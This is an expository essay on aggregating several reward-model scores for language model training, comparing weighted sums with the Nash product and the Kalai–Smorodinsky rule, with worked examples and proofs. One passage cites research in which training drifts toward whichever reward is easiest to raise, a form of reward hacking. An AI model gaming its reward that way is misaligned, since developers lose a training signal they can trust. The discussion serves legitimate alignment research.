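# Combining rewards by multiplication: Nash bargaining, scale invariance and the choice of a reference point

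## Why multiply rewards instead of adding them?

Nash bargaining is a rule for choosing among outcomes that several parties value differently. John Nash proposed it in 1950 for two people dividing the benefits of a deal. The rule multiplies the amounts each person would gain compared with having no deal, and selects the outcome with the largest product. Language model developers face the same kind of problem when they combine several scores for an answer into a single training signal. There is often one score for helpfulness and one for safety, say, or one for each group of users. Most developers add the scores, perhaps with weights. If they multiply gains instead, the arbitrary scale of each score no longer affects which answer ranks highest, but they have to choose a reference point from which to measure the gains, and that choice is also arbitrary.

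### Policies, reward models and values

A language model answers a prompt by drawing one response from many possible ones. Its *policy* sets the probability of each response to each prompt. Developers adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response gets a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For qualities that no formula captures, such as tact, the score comes from a *reward model*, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe. Developers train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. The human data are mostly comparisons between two responses. Developers usually turn these comparisons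 into scores with a statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model.

The *value* of a policy is the average score its responses receive. Training optimizes for a high value, but as Lambert explains, the objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model (the model before reward training). Without this penalty, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

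A policy's value depends on the reward model used to measure it, so a policy judged by two reward models has two values. This is now normal. In *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attribute it to users who expect one model to be accurate, safe, coherent and brief, which leads developers to add a reward for each. The rewards can also come from different people. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) ask which single policy should serve a group whose members each have their own reward function, and hence their own favourite policy.

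### Scores without a common unit

Summing the rewards is straightforward and, according to Liu and colleagues, the general approach, but it makes each reward's weight depend on its range. In one of their experiments, they trained a model to call software tools using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. In a plain sum, going from the worst tool call to the best adds six points, while fixing the format adds one. That six-to-one ratio comes from the ranges someone chose for the two scoring rules, and may or may not reflect how much more important correctness is.

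Even the range of a learned reward model's scores is unknown until someone measures it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token (word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average score was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another. Variances ran from under 0.001 to about 12, so the largest standard deviation was more than a hundred times the smallest. Two successive versions of the same Skywork reward model had averages of −30.4 and −9.3.

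The differences between models are no smaller on normal text than on single tokens. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared the scores of sentences that differed only in whether a worker was "he" or "she". The average gap was 26.975 points for Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM, whose scores were also the most compact in the token test. Taken at face value, these figures would make Eurus more than ten thousand times as biased. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the difference to scale, because a reward model's scores are arbitrary up to a *positive affine transformation*. This means that anyone can multiply all the scores by a positive number (a change of scale) and add a constant to them all (a shift), and the model will still prefer the same responses. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the temperatures recorded for two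 days but not which day was warmer.

A reward model's scores can all be shifted by the same constant because of how the model is trained. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that training fits the differences between scores to people's choices, so the absolute level has no probabilistic meaning. People's own rewards have the same problem. Alamdari and colleagues point out that an observer who watches someone act optimally can recover a reward function that explains the behaviour, but cannot tell it from a rescaled or shifted copy, because each copy leads to the same best policy. For related reasons, economists and moral philosophers have long doubted that one person's satisfaction can be measured against another's.

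### Three policies, added and multiplied

Suppose a developer has two rewards and three candidate policies. Policy A has the values (1, 0), meaning 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second. Policy B has (0, 1), and Policy M is a compromise with (0.8, 0.6). The developer can also mix policies at random. For example, a policy that tosses a coin for each prompt and then acts as M or B has values halfway between theirs, (0.4, 0.8). The table gives the sum and product of each policy's two values, first for the original values and then after four changes that don't affect how either reward ranks the policies, including mixtures.

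| Scores | Sums for A, M, B | Highest sum | Products for A, M, B | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1.4, 1 | M | 0, 0.48, 0 | M |
| Reward 1 times 10 | 10, 8.6, 1 | A | 0, 4.8, 0 | M |
| Reward 2 times 10 | 1, 6.8, 10 | B | 0, 4.8, 0 | M |
| Reward 1 plus 1 | 2, 2.4, 2 | M | 0, 1.08, 1 | a mixture of M and B, 1.125 |
| Reward 1 plus 2 | 3, 3.4, 3 | M | 0, 1.68, 2 | B |

In the original units, the sum ranks the compromise, M, highest, but rescaling either reward can change that. Multiplying reward 1 by any factor above 3 makes A the best option, and multiplying reward 2 by any factor above 2 makes B the best. The scales of the published reward models differ by far more than this. If a developer added the scores from the two of the ten models with the widest and narrowest spreads, the one with the narrowest spread would almost never affect the result.

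An obvious but partial fix is to put the scores on a common scale before adding them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a typical version, used to train an image generator, which subtracts each reward's average over the current batch of outputs and divides by its standard deviation, so that no reward dominates merely because its numbers are big. *DARC* (2026), which deals with choosing among candidate responses when scorers disagree, standardises the scores separately for each prompt. Standardising removes the original units but replaces them with the spread of whatever responses are in the batch, which can be arbitrary too. If we standardise the scores of A, M and B, M has the highest sum. Suppose we then add a fourth candidate that nobody would choose, with scores of (−5, 0). It makes the spread of reward 1 almost six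 times as large, which shrinks every difference on reward 1 accordingly, and B now has the highest sum.

Unlike adding, multiplying rewards ranks policies the same way whatever units the rewards are in. If reward 1 grows tenfold, every policy's product also grows tenfold, so the ranking doesn't change. M has the highest product in each of the first three rows, and no random mixture beats it when we average the mixture's values for each reward before multiplying. The dud makes no difference either.

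Multiplying rewards also favours balance between them, which is an advantage even when their units are comparable. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, object to fixed weighted sums because very different sets of scores can give the same total, and training then drifts towards whichever reward is easiest to raise. In the example, A and an even mixture of A and B, with values of (0.5, 0.5), both have a sum of 1, but their products are 0 and 0.25.

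*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI multiplied rewards in the safety training for GPT-5. One reward model rates a response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, another rates its safety from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two ratings. A response that severely violates the safety policy gets a safety rating of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. If the ratings were added, enough helpfulness could make up for the violation. Liu and colleagues describe a related but cruder method, in which an easy reward counts only once a harder one has passed a threshold, which amounts to multiplying the easy reward by 1 or 0.

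### The price

The last two rows of the table show a drawback of the product. Adding 1 to every score on reward 1 doesn't change which responses that reward prefers, or which policy has the highest sum, since every policy's total rises by 1. But the highest product now belongs to a mixture that acts as M five times out of eight and as B the other three, with values of (0.5, 0.75) in the original scores. If we add 2 instead, the best policy by the product is B, whose original score on reward 1 is 0. Shifting a reward can therefore change the best policy by the product but not by the sum, while the reverse is true of rescaling it.

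This happens because a product weighs changes in proportion to what each party already has. Moving from M towards B lowers reward 1 by two units for each unit that reward 2 gains. Suppose a small step takes 0.1 from the first party and gives 0.05 to the second. In the original scores, the first party has 0.8 and would lose an eighth of it, while the second has 0.6 and would gain a twelfth. The loss is proportionally larger, so the product falls and M remains the choice. After the shift adds 1 to the first party's scores, that party appears to have 1.8. Losing 0.1 is now a loss of only an eighteenth, which is smaller than the second party's gain of a twelfth, so the product rises. Further steps raise it until the proportions balance at (0.5, 0.75) in the original scores. Adding a constant to a party's scores makes it look better off, so the product gives less weight to its further gains.

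Shifting the safety reward's scale would also change how the responses compare. Suppose OpenAI's safety ratings ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, with the same ordering of responses. A maximally helpful response that severely violated the policy would then earn 1 × 1 = 1, and a perfectly safe response of middling helpfulness would earn 0.5 × 2 = 1. On the actual ratings, the same two responses earn 0 and 0.5.

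### The reference point

Nash's rule meets the difficulty by multiplying gains instead of raw values. Each party has a reference value, the level from which its gains count, and the list of these values is the *reference point*. Bargaining theory calls it the disagreement point, because there it stands for what each side would be left with if the talks failed. Write V₁ and V₂ for a policy's two values, and d₁ and d₂ for the reference values. The *Nash product* is

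(V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂),

and the *Nash solution* is the policy that makes it as large as possible, among those with V₁ at least d₁ and V₂ at least d₂. With more parties there are more factors.

The restriction is there because two losses multiply to a positive number. Seven of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested gave negative scores on average. With zero as the reference value and no restriction, a response that scored −10 on two such models would have a product of 100 and beat a response that scored −5 on both, whose product is 25.

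Shifting the scores does no harm if the reference point is explicit and shifts with them. Adding 1 to every score on reward 1, including the reference value, leaves each gain V₁ − d₁ unchanged. The problem in the table arose because the scores shifted while the reference point stayed at zero. In the original scores, this is equivalent to lowering the first party's reference value from 0 to −1, and then to −2. A party does better the higher its reference value is. For example, raising the reference point to (0.8, 0) makes the Nash solution an equal mixture of A and M, with values of (0.9, 0.3).

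Every product of rewards has a reference point, whether or not anybody chose one. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) treats a bargaining problem as ordinary multi-objective optimisation plus a reference point, and notes that designers have to specify this point but usually leave it implicit. In OpenAI's reward it is zero on both ratings, which is defensible because the rating scheme gives a severe violation a safety score of 0. Multiplying the raw scores of two learned reward models also measures gains from zero, but no rating scheme defines what zero means there. This is why Alamdari and colleagues can list maximising a product of rewards among the methods that fail when someone rescales or shifts a reward, although only the shift is a problem for the product.

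### Nash bargaining and Nash equilibrium

The same literature also uses the *Nash equilibrium*, a separate idea named after Nash. It is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. It describes players who act independently, whereas the bargaining rule picks an outcome for parties who will carry it out together.

The "Nash" in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) refers to the Nash equilibrium, not to Nash bargaining. The method trains a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two players then each submit a policy and try to have theirs preferred. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival. The method doesn't measure gains over a reference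 point or multiply one party's gain by another's.

The two ideas can recommend different policies. Munos and colleagues give a case with three kinds of people whose combined preferences run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The equilibrium gives each of the three responses about a third of the probability, while maximising a single reward would settle on one response for everybody. The equilibrium does less well in the example of A, M and B. Suppose each policy always gives one fixed response, each reward belongs to a group of people, and people always prefer the response their group scores higher. If the groups are equally large, every comparison among the three is a tie, and A, B and M are all equilibrium policies. If the first group is 51 per cent of the population, A beats both others and is the only equilibrium. The Nash solution with a reference point of (0, 0) is M in both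 cases, because it depends on how little the first group loses by accepting M instead of A, which can't be seen from comparisons that record only which response each group prefers.

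## Why does dropping the units require a reference point?

Nash described a bargaining problem by its reference point and its *feasible set*, which contains every outcome the parties could reach together. Here, each outcome is a pair of values. Nash assumed that this set is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. That holds whenever the parties can choose between two outcomes by lottery, just as a developer can mix two policies at random. If the reference point lies at (0, 0) and counts as feasible, the feasible set for A, M and B is the four-sided shape with those three policies and (0, 0) at its corners.

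Nash didn't start from the product. He asked what conditions any reasonable rule for picking an outcome should meet, and settled on four, which economists call axioms:

- *Efficiency.* The rule never picks an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for one party and no worse for the other.
- *Symmetry.* If the feasible set looks the same after the parties swap places, and their reference values are equal, they get equal values.
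- *Invariance.* Suppose someone multiplies all of one party's scores by a positive number and adds a constant, and does the same to that party's reference value. The rule still picks the same outcome.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some outcomes drop out, but the rule's pick and the reference point remain, the pick stays the same.

As long as some outcome makes both parties better off, exactly one rule meets all four, and it is to maximise the Nash product.

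### The proof

For simplicity, suppose that no feasible outcome is worse than the reference point for either party. (Otherwise the same proof works with a bigger shape in place of the triangle below.) Exactly one feasible outcome has the largest Nash product, because if two tied, the outcome halfway between them would have a larger product.

We now shift and rescale each party's scores so that the reference point becomes (0, 0) and this best outcome becomes (1, 1). In the example the reference point is already at (0, 0), so we only divide reward 1 by 0.8 and reward 2 by 0.6. M moves to (1, 1), A to (1.25, 0) and B to about (0, 1.67).

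Next, draw the line through (1, 1) on which the two scores add up to 2. It touches the feasible set at (1, 1), and no feasible outcome lies above it. To see why, suppose one did, at (a, b), with a + b greater than 2. By convexity, we could mix a small share ε of that outcome with (1, 1), and the mixture's product would be

1 + ε(a + b − 2) + ε²(a − 1)(b − 1).

The middle term is positive, and for a small enough ε it outweighs the last one. The product would then be above 1, which is impossible because the largest product is 1, at (1, 1). In the example, A's rescaled scores add up to 1.25 and B's to 1.67, both below 2.

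The whole feasible set therefore fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If every point of this triangle were feasible, the parties would get equal scores by symmetry, because the triangle looks the same when they swap places. By efficiency the outcome would lie on the sloping edge, where the only point with equal scores is (1, 1). The actual feasible set is contained in the triangle and includes both (1, 1) and the reference point, so by independence the rule still picks (1, 1). Undoing the rescaling takes (1, 1) back to M, so by invariance the rule picks M in the original scores.

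The argument doesn't depend on the particular example, so any rule that meets the four axioms always picks the outcome with the largest product. Picking the largest product also meets all four axioms. For instance, removing outcomes that weren't picked doesn't change which outcome has the largest product.

Independence is the most disputed axiom. In the example's original scores, the large triangle has corners at (1.6, 0) and (0, 1.2), which no available policy achieves, yet the proof solves the problem for this triangle first and then applies the answer to the real problem. The axiom also keeps M as the answer if B's score on reward 2 drops from 1 to 0.7, though some would say this drop weakens the second party's claim. Kalai and Smorodinsky later replaced independence with a different condition.

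### The axioms without the reference point

We need the reference point even when nobody is bargaining, because the axioms contradict one another without it.

Suppose a developer has only A, B and their mixtures, so the feasible set is the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). By symmetry, the rule picks the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which is the policy C that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B. Now suppose the developer can no longer act as B more than half the time. The feasible set shrinks to the line from A to C, and by independence the rule still picks C.

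We now double reward 1 and subtract 1 from the result, and we double reward 2. A stays at (1, 0) and C moves to (0, 1). The developer then faces the original problem with C in B's place, so the rule has to pick the point halfway between A and C, but it can't pick both that point and C.

A reference point at (0, 0) removes the contradiction, because the rewriting moves it to (−1, 0) and the two problems no longer look alike. Measured from (−1, 0), C offers gains of 1 and 1, with a product of 1, while the halfway point's product is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so C correctly remains the choice.

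### Rankings when scale and shift are both free

Nash's rule picks a single outcome, but reinforcement learning needs a ranking because it has to compare many policies while searching for a good one. Social choice theory studies such rankings. Its founding result is an impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, using only people's orderings of the options. In 1970 Amartya Sen added numerical utilities and asked which changes to those numbers should leave the collective ranking unchanged. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys the answers.

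Most of these answers rest on the assumption that the ranking of two policies depends only on the scores of those two. Under that assumption, a ranking that ignores each party's scale and shift can't depend on how much each party gains or loses. For example, the first party scores M and A at 0.8 and 1, and the second scores them at 0.6 and 0. Multiplying the first party's scores by 500 and subtracting 400 gives 0 and 100. Dividing the second party's scores by 600 gives 0.001 and 0. In the new scores, the first party gains 100 points from moving from M to A and the second loses 0.001, but the ranking of M and A must stay the same.

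*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives the general formula. Multiplying by (v′ − u′)/(v − u) and then adding a suitable constant turns a party's scores u and v into any other two numbers u′ and v′. The multiplier is positive whenever the new numbers are in the same order as the old. The only information left in the scores is which policy each party prefers, which is the information Arrow started from.

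With two parties, Arrow's conclusion follows in a few steps. Two policies are in conflict when the first party prefers one and the second party prefers the other. Since only the order counts, every conflict has the same result: the first party always wins, the second always wins, or they always tie. If they always tied, A and B would tie. An imaginary policy D with scores of (1.1, 0.1) is better than A for both parties, so it would rank above A and therefore above B. But D and B are also in conflict, so they should tie. This contradiction rules out ties, so one party, which Arrow called a dictator, must win every conflict, however little it gains and however much the other loses.

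Blackorby and Bossert credit Sen with showing more generally that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when people's preferences are given as numbers instead of orderings, if each person's numbers can be rescaled and shifted independently. Dropping the efficiency requirement doesn't help either. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a ranking that ignores each person's scale and shift and treats everyone alike must rank all outcomes as equal.

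### How a third outcome helps

The Nash product avoids this result by dropping the assumption that only two policies matter at a time. Every comparison brings in a third outcome, the reference point. The quantity that decides the matter for each party is a ratio of gains,

(value of one policy − reference value) / (value of the other − reference value).

Adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the ratio of two differences unchanged. With only two scores, nothing but their order is preserved under both changes. A third score provides a second difference, so there is also a ratio that both changes preserve.

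The third outcome doesn't have to be a fallback, and there can be more than one. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe *relative utilitarianism*, which rescales each party's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, then adds the rescaled scores. Arrow objected that adding an option everybody considers the worst could change the ranking of the top options. The standardised sum in the earlier example had the same fault. A fixed reference point avoids this problem because it stays the same when options are added or removed.

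Alamdari and colleagues go further and compare each policy with the entire set of policies. Under their criterion, quantile fairness, each person judges a policy by the fraction of all possible policies that they consider worse. Rescaling or shifting a person's scores doesn't change this fraction. They prove that some policy always gives everybody a fraction of at least 1/e, about 37 per cent. In the example, M does much better. The first party prefers it to 80 per cent of all the mixtures of A, M and B, and the second party prefers it to 60 per cent. The weakness is that these percentages depend on which policies are in the set. If the model could also give another response with the same scores as A's, more of the possible policies would resemble A, and M's percentages would become 64 and 84, even though neither party's preferences had changed.

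### Why a fixed zero leads to the product

Suppose instead that everyone agrees on what a score of zero means, that all scores are positive, and that only the units are arbitrary. We can then compare two policies using ratios. For example, the first party's score for M might be 80 per cent of its score for A. Showing that the ratios should be multiplied together takes a simple further argument.

M scores (0.8, 0.6) and an imaginary policy E scores (0.48, 1), so both have a product of 0.48. Multiplying the first party's scores by 1.25 turns M into (1, 0.6) and E into (0.6, 1), which are mirror images. A ranking that treats the parties alike must rank these equally, and since units don't matter, M and E were also tied before the scores were multiplied. The same argument works for any two policies with equal products. If one policy has the larger product, we can imagine lowering both its scores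 until the products match. The lowered version ties with the other policy, and the original is better than the lowered version for both parties, so the original ranks higher. Policies are therefore ranked by their products. Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, cites Hervé Moulin for the general result that, with positive scores, the three conditions of equal treatment, efficiency and indifference to units single out the unweighted product.

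d’Aspremont and Gevers prove a broader theorem that doesn't assume equal treatment. It uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Multiplying a party's scores by 10 adds the same constant to all their logarithms, so a ranking that ignores units also ignores constants added to each party's log scores. Whether a change is an improvement then depends only on how much it adds to each log score, and not on the starting point. If gaining 1 on the first log score makes up for losing 2 on the second in one place, it does so everywhere, and gaining half as much makes up for losing half as much. On a graph of the log scores, equally good policies lie on parallel straight lines. The ranking is a weighted sum of logarithms, λ₁ log V₁ + λ₂ log V₂, which is the logarithm of

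V₁^λ₁ × V₂^λ₂.

The proof also needs efficiency, which makes both weights positive, and continuity, which rules out sudden reversals when scores change very slightly. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) verifies that the product of a policy's values satisfies a form of continuity. If one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the first. For example, the even mixture of A and B has a product of 0.25, which puts it between A and M, and it ties with a policy that acts as M about 46 per cent of the time and as A otherwise.

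### Exponents are weights

If the parties count equally, the exponents are equal and we can drop them. Otherwise somebody has to choose them, so the product still needs weights, in the form of exponents. Unlike the weights in a sum, these mean the same thing whatever the units. Exponents of 9 and 1 mean that a 1 per cent rise in the first party's gain makes up for a fall of about 9 per cent in the second's, but a weight of 9 on reward 1 in a sum has no meaning until we know the units of both rewards.

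In the example, with the reference point at (0, 0), M is the best policy when the first party has between 40 and 80 per cent of the total exponent. At 90 per cent, the best policy is an equal mixture of A and M, with values of (0.9, 0.3). Raising the first party's reference value to 0.8 led to the same mixture, so we couldn't tell from the outcome alone whether a developer had given the first party a bigger exponent or a higher reference value.

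### Three claims about invariance

The reference point explains how three statements in the literature can all be true, although they appear to conflict. Nash took as an axiom that his solution is affine invariant. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) write in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that Nash welfare is scale invariant, and conclude that developers don't need to tune the relative scales of different rewards. As mentioned earlier, Alamdari and colleagues claim that a product of rewards is not affine invariant. These statements concern different changes, and the table applies each change to reward 1 in the example.

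| Claim | Change to reward 1 | Reference value for reward 1 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nash solution is affine invariant | times 10, plus 10 | moves from 0 to 10 | M |
| Nash welfare is scale invariant | times 10 | stays at 0 | M |
| Nash welfare is not affine invariant | times 10, plus 10 | stays at 0 | a mixture of M and B |

"Nash welfare" here means the product of the raw values, or a root of that product, which ranks policies the same way. Fan and colleagues' practical advice holds only if nobody moves the zero point, for example by adding a fixed bonus to one reward to keep the numbers positive.

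Using the product therefore requires no assumption about how one party's points convert into the other's, but it does require treating the two zeros as equivalent, since each marks the level from which that party's gains begin to count. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that in any ranking that ignores units but keeps the zero fixed, the fixed origin is itself information that we can compare across people.

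### Which scores have a natural zero

Some quantities have a natural zero. Hedden and Nebel (2024, *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*) distinguish three kinds of scale. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. An *interval scale*, such as Celsius, also has meaningful differences, but its unit and zero are arbitrary. A *ratio scale*, such as those for mass and length, has an arbitrary unit but a meaningful zero, so one thing can be twice as long as another.

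Nebel explains that the standard way to get a ratio scale is *extensive measurement*, which requires a way to join two objects into a third, such as laying rods end to end. Comparisons of joined objects must also follow certain rules. For instance, adding the same rod to each of two others must not change which is longer, and enough copies of a short rod, laid end to end, must be longer than any single rod. We can then assign numbers to objects so that the number for a joined object is the sum of the numbers for its parts. These numbers are unique except for the unit. We can't choose where zero goes, because it must be assigned to whatever makes no difference when added.

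By this test, the number of checks that a program passes has a natural zero, because the counts from two separate sets of checks add up. A rating of its style from 1 to 5 has no natural zero, because combining a program rated 2 with one rated 3 doesn't make a program rated 5. Well-being is a harder case. One proposal is to combine pleasant or painful episodes by placing one after the other, so that a neutral episode is one that makes a life neither better nor worse. Nebel considers it an open question whether this or any other method works for well-being.

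Even a natural zero is not enough if scores can fall below it. Unlike lengths, the scores of lives can be negative, because a life can contain more pain than pleasure. If we treat two parties alike, outcomes with scores of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) tie. Doubling the first party's scores and halving the second's gives (2, −0.5) and (−2, 0.5), which should also tie, since only the units have changed. But they can't, because (2, −0.5) is better than (1, −1) for both parties, and (−2, 0.5) is worse than (−1, 1) for both. Nebel proves that this kind of contradiction is unavoidable for larger groups too. If we give up equal treatment but insist on continuity, a theorem by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark shows that one party must again be a dictator.

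This is the deeper reason the Nash solution considers only outcomes at least as good as the reference point. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the Nash ranking does not specify an order for the other outcomes. A developer who trains on the Nash product will encounter policies with such outcomes and needs a separate rule for them.

Different rewards can also have different kinds of scale. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that covers this case. Suppose we sort the dimensions into two or more groups, each with its own kind of scale, and can't compare scores across groups. If the scores can be any real numbers, every continuous and efficient ranking that respects these limits depends on only one group. A developer who multiplies the number of checks passed by a style rating faces a version of this problem. The first score has a natural zero, but that doesn't determine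 the zero of the second.

### Changing the units or changing the facts

Hedden and Nebel don't accept that such theorems rule out sensible compromises. Building on work by Michael Morreau and Weymark, they object to the invariance axioms themselves. Suppose that every number for an object's length, width and height doubles. Either the object really is twice as big in each direction, or someone has switched from inches to half-inches. The new numbers are the same in both cases. A switch of units obviously shouldn't affect a ranking, but the axioms also require the ranking to stay the same when the objects really change, and that requirement needs a separate argument.

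The proof with M and E relied on the stronger requirement. Multiplying the first party's scores by 1.25 gave (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). If this only relabels the scores, the ranking of M and E stays the same. But the proof then treated the two parties' new scores as comparable. This requires treating the relabelled pair like a pair of policies that really give the first party 25 per cent more, and someone who knew what each party's points were worth might rank the policies differently in the two cases.

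Hedden and Nebel would attach units to the scores, as a physicist writes "5 kilograms" instead of "5". A developer could then set an exchange rate, such as ten passed checks for one point of style, and add the results. If the checks were counted in dozens, the developer would adjust the rate to match and the ranking would stay the same. So arbitrary units are not a reason to avoid adding scores, as long as someone can defend an exchange rate.

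The invariance axioms have a better defence for learned reward models. Hedden and Nebel mention the argument that a ranking shouldn't depend on differences nobody could detect, though they consider it contentious. People's preferences don't reveal the units of their rewards, so a developer has no grounds for choosing a particular exchange rate without further evidence, such as how much of one reward people would give up for another. Preferences don't reveal the zero point of each reward either, so the same argument gives no grounds for choosing one.

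## How does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution differ?

Nash's rule cancels the units of each reward by including one extra outcome, the reference point, in every comparison. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, also use the best result each party could hope for. Their rule gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, traces the rule to work by Howard Raiffa in 1953. Kalai and Smorodinsky added a set of axioms that only this rule meets.

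### The line to the ideal point

A party's *ideal value* is the highest value it could get from any outcome that leaves nobody below their reference value. The *ideal point* is the list of all parties' ideal values. In the example, with the reference point at (0, 0), the ideal point is (1, 1), which combines A's score on reward 1 with B's score on reward 2. No policy achieves both scores.

If u₁ is the first party's ideal value, a policy gives that party the fraction

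(V₁ − d₁) / (u₁ − d₁)

of its largest possible gain. On a graph, the outcomes at which both parties get equal fractions lie on the straight line from the reference point to the ideal point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the last feasible outcome on this line. Here the two values are equal all along the line, which meets the frontier between B and M. On that stretch V₂ = 1 − V₁/2, so the solution is (2/3, 2/3). A policy that acts as M five times out of six and as B otherwise achieves it. Nash's rule picks M itself, with (0.8, 0.6).

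The fraction is a ratio of two differences between scores, like the ratio of gains behind Nash's rule, so scale and shift both cancel if d₁ and u₁ change along with the scores. The ideal value changes automatically because the developer computes it from the scores, but the developer has to move the reference value separately. If reward 1 rises by 1 and its reference value stays at 0, the solution moves to (0.5, 0.75) in the original scores, which also maximizes the Nash product after that shift. After a shift of 2, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (0.4, 0.8), while the Nash product is highest at B.

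Garrido-Merchán lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as "not scale invariant". This is a mistake, since scale invariance is one of the solution's 1975 axioms. The accompanying example shows the effect of risk aversion instead. Two people share a pie. The first values a share x at x, and the second, who dislikes risk, values the remainder at √(1 − x). Nash's rule gives the first person two thirds of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 0.618 of it. Multiplying either person's values by ten changes neither split. The square root does more than change the units, because it makes the first slices count for more than later ones. As a result, both rules give the second person less than the half they would get if they valued pie in proportion to its size.

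### Monotonicity in place of independence

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and invariance. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that one party's value not fall when new outcomes become available and the other party's ideal value stays the same. The rationale is that such an expansion can only raise what the first party could get at each level of the other's value.

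Nash's rule violates this condition. Suppose the developer finds a new policy F with values (1, 0.5), which is as good as A for the first party and half a point better for the second. The first party's ideal value is still 1, so the condition requires that the second party not end up worse off. But F's Nash product is 0.5, compared with 0.48 for M, so F becomes the Nash solution and the second party's value drops from 0.6 to 0.5. Adding F doesn't change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

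If we remove every outcome in which reward 2 exceeds 0.8 from the example with A, M and B, we lose B and the mixtures closest to it. M is still available, so it remains the Nash solution. But the ideal point falls to (1, 0.8), and the line to it meets the frontier at about (0.77, 0.62).

| Available outcomes | Ideal point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, M, B and mixtures | (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.67, 0.67) |
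| The same, with F added | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| The original set, without values above 0.8 on reward 2 | (1, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.77, 0.62) |

In the last row, the second party loses about 0.05 because options that neither rule had chosen were removed. Someone who defends Nash's rule would say that the removal is irrelevant, since nobody was going to give the second party more than 0.8, and that there's no reason to reopen the old agreement while it is still possible. A developer might also find Nash's rule convenient, because ruling out an extreme policy that nobody would deploy doesn't change the chosen policy.

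The argument for the other reaction is that the removed options were part of the second party's claim. If the outcome stayed at (2/3, 2/3), the second party would have 83 per cent of its largest possible gain and the first party only 67 per cent. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, similarly describes the usual criticism of independence as being that a solution could, or even should, depend on the shape of the feasible set.

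Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies independence and the other three axioms, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies monotonicity and those three, so no rule satisfies all five. Kıbrıs gives a short proof of the second claim. Nash's proof began with a triangle that included impossible outcomes, but this one begins with a smaller shape in which every outcome is feasible. The shape has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1). It stays the same when the parties swap places, so by symmetry and efficiency the rule picks (2/3, 2/3). The full feasible set contains this shape and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity each party must get at least 2/3 there too. No other feasible outcome gives both parties that much, so the rule still picks (2/3, 2/3). For any other two-party problem, we first shift and rescale the scores to put the reference point at (0, 0)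 and the ideal point at (1, 1).

The two rules have more in common than their axioms suggest. Rachmilevitch notes that, with two parties, both rules guarantee each party at least half of its largest possible gain, which is what it could expect if a coin toss decided who got their way. Hervé Moulin proved that Nash's rule is the only one that combines this guarantee with independence, so its defenders can argue for it without starting from the other three axioms. However, neither rule makes the choices that a single person with consistent preferences over lotteries would make. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that neither is consistent with a rational aggregation rule. For instance, if policies A and B were the only options, both rules would pick an even mixture over either one, but someone who ranks lotteries by their expected value never strictly prefers a coin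 toss to both of its possible results.

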